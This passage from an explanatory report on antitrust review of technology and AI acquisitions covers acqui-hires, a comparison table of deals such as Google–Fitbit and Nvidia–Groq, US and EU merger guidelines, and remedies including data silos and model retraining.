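ICLE also argued that data could not be decisive, because Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple had far more of it than OpenAI and still fell behind. Google's Gemini models have since caught up with the leaders, but the observation still fits what the FTC's staff found. Platforms with plenty of data were paying for access to people who knew how to build large models, so know-how was probably scarcer than data at the time. However, it is hard for one company to keep know-how for long, because it spreads when people change jobs.

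ICLE grouped the Inflection deal with the minority investments and saw little risk in any of them. But an investment leaves a start-up with its team and more money, while an acqui-hire takes away the people the start-up needs to compete. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal made this point in a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department. The letter, quoted by 许, called deals such as Nvidia's with Groq mergers in all but name. 许 adds that some start-ups have been left nearly empty shells, though others, including Groq, have kept operating.

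Inflection is an example of the risk. Five months after its deal with Microsoft, it limited free use of Pi to save computing power, and it turned to selling AI to businesses. But it had been struggling to win users before the deal, and its team might have broken up anyway. The CMA found that Inflection was not an important competitor, so little competition was lost even if the deal weakened the company.

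Groq is a harder case, because Nvidia already dominated AI chips and Groq was one of the few companies with a working alternative for inference. Groq's technology may reach many more customers through Nvidia than it would have alone, but they will have to buy it from the company Groq was founded to compete with.

Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the agency had begun examining whether companies were designing such deals to escape review. A notification rule for large acqui-hires would let officials look at them before the staff move, but it would be difficult to write. It would have to apply to a platform that takes nearly a whole team along with a licence, without making every company report hiring a few engineers from a competitor.

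## How the cases compare

The table lists the main deals in the order they became public. Information counts as a formal ground if an authority relied on it in a decision, a complaint or formal objections.

| Deal | Version of the concern | Main authority | Was information a formal ground? | Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google–Waze | Pooling | OFT | No, though the OFT considered the data loop | Cleared, 2013 | None |
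| Intel–Mobileye | Pooling | US, German and South Korean authorities | No published reasoning | Cleared, 2017 | None |
| Google–Fitbit | All three | European Commission | Yes, for advertising | Approved with conditions, 2020 | Data silo and access pledges |
| Amazon–Zoox | Pooling, secrets | None known | No | Completed, 2020 | None |
| Nvidia–Arm | Secrets, channel | FTC, CMA, European Commission | Yes, in the FTC's complaint | Abandoned, 2022 | Firewall and access pledges offered |
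| Amazon–iRobot | Pooling, channel | European Commission, FTC | No, the Commission dropped it | Abandoned, 2024 | None |
| Qualcomm–Autotalks | Channel | European Commission, CMA, SAMR | No | Abandoned, 2024; completed, 2025 | None |
| Microsoft–Inflection | Know-how | CMA | No | Cleared, 2024 | None |
| Nvidia–Run:ai | Channel | European Commission | No | Cleared, 2024 | None |
| Google–Wiz | Secrets, channel | European Commission | No, considered and rejected | Cleared, 2026 | None |
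| Meta–Scale AI | Secrets | None known | No | Completed, 2025 | None |
| Nvidia–Groq | Know-how | US Justice Department | None known | Completed, 2025; inquiry open | None |
| Nvidia–Hugging Face | Channel, secrets | US Justice Department | Not yet known | Under review | Public promises only |
| SpaceX–Tesla | Pooling, channel | None | No | Talks ended, 2026 | None |

Authorities formally objected on information grounds in only two of the fourteen cases, Fitbit and Arm, and in both they also objected to foreclosure. The Fitbit data silo is the only remedy in the table that an authority imposed because of data pooling.

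In each deal that ran into trouble, some companies would have struggled to go elsewhere. Chip designers relied on Arm, vacuum makers sold through Amazon, and carmakers were choosing among three suppliers of V2X chips. These were not the deals that involved the most data. Authorities cleared the deals where they found good alternatives, as with Waze, Run:ai and Wiz.

No court has ruled on whether any of these deals would harm competition. Nvidia, Amazon and Qualcomm each abandoned its deal before a final decision, so the strongest objections remain allegations. The two deals that most clearly brought people with inside knowledge to the larger company, Meta's with Scale and Nvidia's with Groq, went through without an ordinary merger review.

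### What the US guidelines cover

Merger guidelines are an authority's published account of how it analyses deals. The FTC and the Justice Department issued the current ones in December 2023, partly because many people thought the agencies had let large platforms buy other companies too freely. The guidelines do not bind the courts. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told staff in February 2025 that they would stay in force under the Trump administration. Snyder (2026) still treated them as current that August in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*.

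The 2023 US Merger Guidelines give the agencies a basis for acting on all three versions of the information-monopoly concern. Guideline 5 covers foreclosure and mergers that give a firm access to its rivals' sensitive information. Guideline 6 covers deals that entrench a dominant position. Guideline 9, on platforms, includes acquisitions that speed up the accumulation of data advantages. Guidelines 4 and 8 also matter for small targets. Guideline 4 covers acquisitions of firms that might have entered the buyer's market, and Guideline 8 lets the agencies challenge a series of purchases for their combined effect.

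Guidelines 6, 8 and 9 contain no threshold for market concentration. An agency can therefore use them to challenge a purchase that adds nothing to the buyer's market share, but it needs other evidence that the purchase matters.

### Whether the agencies have used them

Snyder, an economist at Yale, counted 41 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft initiated between January 2024 and June 2026. The publicly known prices total more than $45 billion. The agencies did not sue to block any of the deals, but China's economic planning agency blocked one, Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus.

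The agencies might have had nothing to object to, so Snyder examined ten of the deals more closely. The sample included purchases and acqui-hires, and spanned the Biden and Trump administrations. In all ten, Snyder found facts that fitted one of the newer theories. Google's purchase of Wiz, for example, fitted Guideline 6 because it made a neutral supplier part of Google's own product range. The agencies could also have used Guideline 8, since Alphabet had made eight AI-related deals in 21 months for more than $40 billion.

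In the same period the agencies did sue over two other large technology mergers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks and Synopsys' purchase of Ansys. The companies in each deal competed directly, and both deals closed after the parties agreed to sell some overlapping businesses. The agencies could have brought those cases under the previous guidelines.

Snyder's explanation is that the newer theories show a merger can cause harm under certain conditions, but a court wants proof that those conditions hold, which may not exist until years after the deal. Snyder cites a model by the economists Condorelli and Padilla in which a dominant platform enters a second market and makes its users agree to let it combine their data from both. If rivals cannot match the combined data, the platform can undercut them until they leave, but if rivals can get equivalent data elsewhere,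 users just get a more integrated product. An agency has to predict which outcome will occur.

This fits the cases in the table well, particularly the Commission's choice to argue about search rankings rather than floor plans when Amazon tried to buy iRobot. But the ten-deal test is weaker evidence than it seems, because Snyder picked the sample so that Guidelines 4, 6 and 9 would each have at least two candidates. It is therefore unsurprising that every deal fitted at least one guideline. Snyder also does not argue that the agencies would have won.

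The guidelines may have had some effect even though no lawsuits followed. Companies may have avoided some purchases because of them, and the Justice Department investigated at least two of the 41 deals, Wiz and Character.AI. The study leaves out Nvidia, whose deals with Groq and Hugging Face have drawn the closest recent attention. Snyder considers another explanation for the result, that platforms structured deals to avoid notification. This probably explains some of it, but it cannot explain Wiz, because Google notified regulators of that deal.

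### The EU's new guidelines

According to EUbusiness, the guidelines that the European Commission adopted in December 2026 replace separate documents from 2004 and 2008 and include its first guidance on killer acquisitions. The details below come from the Commission's draft of 30 April, *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), and the final wording may differ.

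#### Entrenchment

Under the draft, a merger can entrench a dominant position if:

- at least one of the merging firms is already dominant;
- the assets it gains relate to the market it dominates;
- those assets are important for competing there, and the firm's control of them makes it harder for rivals to enter or grow.

The draft gives data as an example of an important asset, citing the Fitbit decision. The Commission also considers whether rivals can respond effectively, so an authority reviewing a robotaxi operator's purchase of a camera company would still have to show that rivals could not film comparable roads.

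The theory gained support in court before the Commission adopted the final guidelines. In September the General Court (2026) upheld the Commission's 2023 decision to stop Booking, the hotel-booking company, from buying the flight-booking company eTraveli. The court found errors in the Commission's calculations and accepted that the deal might add only a few tenths of a per cent to Booking's share of the hotel market. It still found significant harm, because hotel booking had strong network effects, Booking was far ahead of its rivals, and flights were one of the few routes to hotel customers that it did not already dominate.

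That reasoning could help an authority bring a case based on data. A large buyer's reducible error falls by only about 2% when it absorbs a small target, according to the earlier illustrative figures for driving data. After the Booking ruling, a gain that small need not defeat the case if it makes a dominant firm harder to challenge. The court also rejected the argument that offering customers a more convenient service cannot count as harm. Google had made a similar argument about Fitbit when it accused the Commission of inventing an "efficiency offence".

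But the General Court relied on strong network effects, and data effects are usually weaker. An authority would have to prove that the loop works before applying the court's reasoning. Booking disagreed with the judgment and told PhocusWire that it was considering an appeal.

#### Rivals' secrets and slow foreclosure

The European Commission's draft treats access to rivals' sensitive information as a possible harm even without foreclosure. This information includes customer data, user data and facts about product performance. A contract that forbids the merged firm from using it counts in the firm's favour but is not decisive. Under this approach, the Commission might examine more closely what the buyer in a deal like Google–Wiz could learn from customers' systems.

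The draft also covers foreclosure that loses money at first. Where firms need a minimum amount of data or users to survive, a company may cut rivals off now to weaken them over several years. A calculation based on this year's profits would miss that. Nvidia's possible reasons for favouring its own chips on Hugging Face are a good example.

Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says that claims about distant effects need stronger evidence to satisfy the EU courts. It predicts that the changes will be neutral overall, treating firms with entrenched power more strictly and some other deals more leniently. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that the evidence on "data moats" is thin and industry-specific.

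#### The innovation shield

Under the draft, certain purchases of small innovative companies would also face no objection in principle. For example, a deal is protected if the buyer is not active in the target's field or a closely related one. Where the fields overlap or connect, protection depends on limits such as a 40% market share and, in some cases, on at least three other independent firms having similar research projects. The purchase of a start-up can still qualify if it exceeds those limits, unless the buyer is the largest firm in the market or a "gatekeeper", a platform the EU has designated for special rules.

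Google and Nvidia would seldom qualify for that exception when they buy companies close to their main businesses. Amazon's purchase of Zoox is less clear because Amazon had no robotaxis. The exception might have covered the deal if Zoox counted as small and the Commission did not treat Amazon's sales of cloud computing to self-driving developers as a closely related business.

### How the remedies compare

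| Remedy | Version it answers | What someone has to monitor | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data silo | Pooling | Who opens the data, and which systems and models use it | The data's influence gets out through a trained model |
| Firewall | Rivals' secrets | Staff contacts, job moves and shared meetings | People remember what they have learned |
| Access pledge | Control of a channel | Price, quality, timing and support for each rival | Rivals get a worse service that is hard to prove, or the pledge expires |
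| Prohibition | All three | Licences, hiring and minority stakes between the same firms | It also stops the benefits, and the buyer may get the knowledge another way |

A silo is easier to audit than a firewall, but it does not give rivals access to the data. This limitation does not matter if the harm comes from what the buyer gains, as the Commission argued about Fitbit's health data and advertising. With driving data, however, a small rival may lose far more by lacking the target's recordings than the buyer gains by having them. A silo would leave that rival no better off and would prevent the buyer from using the recordings too. Requiring the buyer to license them to several developers would address the rival's loss better, if privacy law allowed it.

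Access pledges protect rivals only as far as their terms reach and only until they expire. In 2011 the US Justice Department let Google buy ITA, whose software searched airline fares for many travel websites. For five years, Google had to keep licensing the software to those websites and keep their confidential information behind a firewall. In 2017, about a year after these conditions expired, Google announced that it would close the version of the service offered to smaller developers. That may have been an ordinary business decision, but the pledge could no longer prevent it. Google's commitments on Fitbit run for ten years, which gives rivals longer to find alternatives.

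A pledge can also fail while it is still in force. When the American concert promoter Live Nation merged with Ticketmaster in 2010, it promised not to retaliate against venues that chose another ticket seller. In 2019 the Justice Department said the company had repeatedly broken this promise, and extended the conditions by five and a half years. The department needed years to establish this, even though a threat to move a concert is much easier to recognise than software that runs slightly slower on a rival's chip.

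Prohibiting an acquisition requires no inspection of databases, but it only stops a change of ownership. A company that could not buy a robotaxi developer might license the developer's code and hire its engineers, so an authority would have to watch for that or write the order to cover it.

#### Whether a silo can work after training

Each batch of training data changes a model's parameters slightly. No particular file or parameter ends up containing the acquired company's contribution, so locking the original database does not remove it. If a model trained on the restricted data then labels new recordings or trains a smaller model, the later system also benefits from that data, even though nobody has accessed the original database.

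A silo therefore works best when it starts before any training. It should cover labels, models and the models' outputs as well as raw data, and the developer should have to record which datasets go into every training run. An auditor can compare those records with the list of restricted data. Such a rule has to apply early, because in the Waze deal Google was already using reports from Waze's drivers when the OFT opened its inquiry.

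If training has already happened, the clearest remedy is to delete the model and retrain it without the data. In 2021, the FTC imposed a similar remedy on Everalbum, a photo app that had to delete customers' pictures and the facial recognition models it had developed with them. That was a consumer-protection case about a small firm, and retraining a leading AI model would cost far more.

Researchers have looked for ways to make a model "unlearn" data with less computation than full retraining. *Machine Unlearning*, by Bourtoule and colleagues, describes a method that divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If all of a target's data is in one of twenty equal parts, the developer has to retrain only about a twentieth of the system. But the developer must plan for this from the start, and models trained on smaller parts can be less accurate.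 Other methods adjust the finished model directly, which is faster, but it is hard to verify that they have removed the data's influence rather than made it less visible.

So a silo can work with trained models, but mainly as a rule about future training. It is a poor way to undo pooling that has already happened.

### The two possible mistakes

An authority can clear a deal that turns out to be harmful, or stop one that would have been useful. If it knew the stakes, it could compare them with a simple rule. It would block the deal when

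p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is the probability that the deal is harmful, H is the size of the harm if so, and B is the benefit otherwise.

Suppose a robotaxi acquisition has a 25% chance of causing $4 billion of harm and a 75% chance of bringing $500 million of benefits. The expected harm is $1 billion and the expected benefit is $375 million, so the rule favours blocking it. The CMA would have to clear the same deal under the British test for a final decision, because harm is less likely than not. The Furman report proposed in 2019 that the CMA weigh the size of possible harm as well as its likelihood, but the government did not adopt the change.

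The proposal suits the information-monopoly concern, which is about an unlikely but large and lasting harm. But nobody knows p or H, and the measurements of driving data don't support a confident estimate of either.

#### Deals that nobody reported

Authorities never assess most purchases by large platforms. Snyder notes that a 2021 FTC study identified 616 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but did not need a filing for other reasons. Where the target's age was known, at least 39% of targets were less than five years old.

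The study shows how much the agencies did not see, but it did not assess whether any of the deals harmed competition. It also found that more than three quarters of the deals included clauses that stopped founders and key employees from competing with the buyer. Knowledge usually spreads when people change jobs, and these clauses temporarily blocked that route.

#### Killer acquisitions

The best evidence that companies buy rivals' projects to end them comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma followed drug projects after their developers were acquired. The new owner was less likely to continue a project that overlapped with one of its own drugs, especially if the owner faced little competition. They estimated that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. These deals clustered just below the threshold for notifying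 US authorities, which suggests some buyers were trying to avoid a review.

This is unusually easy to study in the drug industry, because developers register their trials and researchers can tell whether two drugs treat the same disease in the same way. It is harder to study in software. *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) examined 175 purchases by the same five platforms between 2015 and 2017. The buyers shut down most of the targets' products, but usually seemed to want the technology and staff for their own services. Only one purchase looked like a possible killer acquisition.

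That result is only partly reassuring. A platform that buys a company for its data or engineers keeps using what it bought, so a search for killer acquisitions will miss the deals that create an information monopoly. It will also miss deals where the target, had it stayed independent, would have supplied the platform's rivals.

Wrongly blocked mergers are even harder to count, because nobody can observe the products they would have produced. The most visible possible case in the table is iRobot, which became insolvent, though it was in decline before the review began. Targets can also find an alternative to being acquired, as Arm did when it listed its shares.

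### Correcting the problem later

An authority that clears a merger can still bring a monopoly case if the buyer later abuses its position. By then there are contracts, prices and internal documents to examine. Snyder thinks such cases should be the main way to apply the newer theories in technology markets.

The US search case against Google is the best example of what a monopoly suit can achieve. The government sued in October 2020 and won in 2024. The ruling was mainly about Google's payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, but it also treated data as important. Google received about nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and it used people's searches and clicks to improve its results. The judge could rely on Google's own experiments and its engineers' testimony, evidence that no merger authority could have had when Google was small.

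In September 2025 the court ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of the data behind its search index and some of its records of how users interact with results. The court excluded advertising data, required privacy protections, and provided for a technical committee to help supervise the arrangement. The judgment lasts six years. Unlike a silo, this remedy gives rivals the data they lack. It resembles what Prüfer proposed for markets that depend on user data.

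Competitors did not get the data quickly. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department filed its own appeal in February, more than five years after the government sued. A search engine that closed in 2022 because it lacked data would gain nothing from the order, and old queries lose value as people search for new things.

Attempts to undo an acquisition years later can also fail. In 2020 the FTC sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, neither of which it had opposed at the time. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the FTC because it had not shown that the company, now called Meta, still had a monopoly. TikTok and YouTube had become strong competitors. By then the court had much better evidence than the FTC had in 2012, but it could not tell from that evidence whether there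 would have been more competition in the meantime if Instagram had stayed independent.
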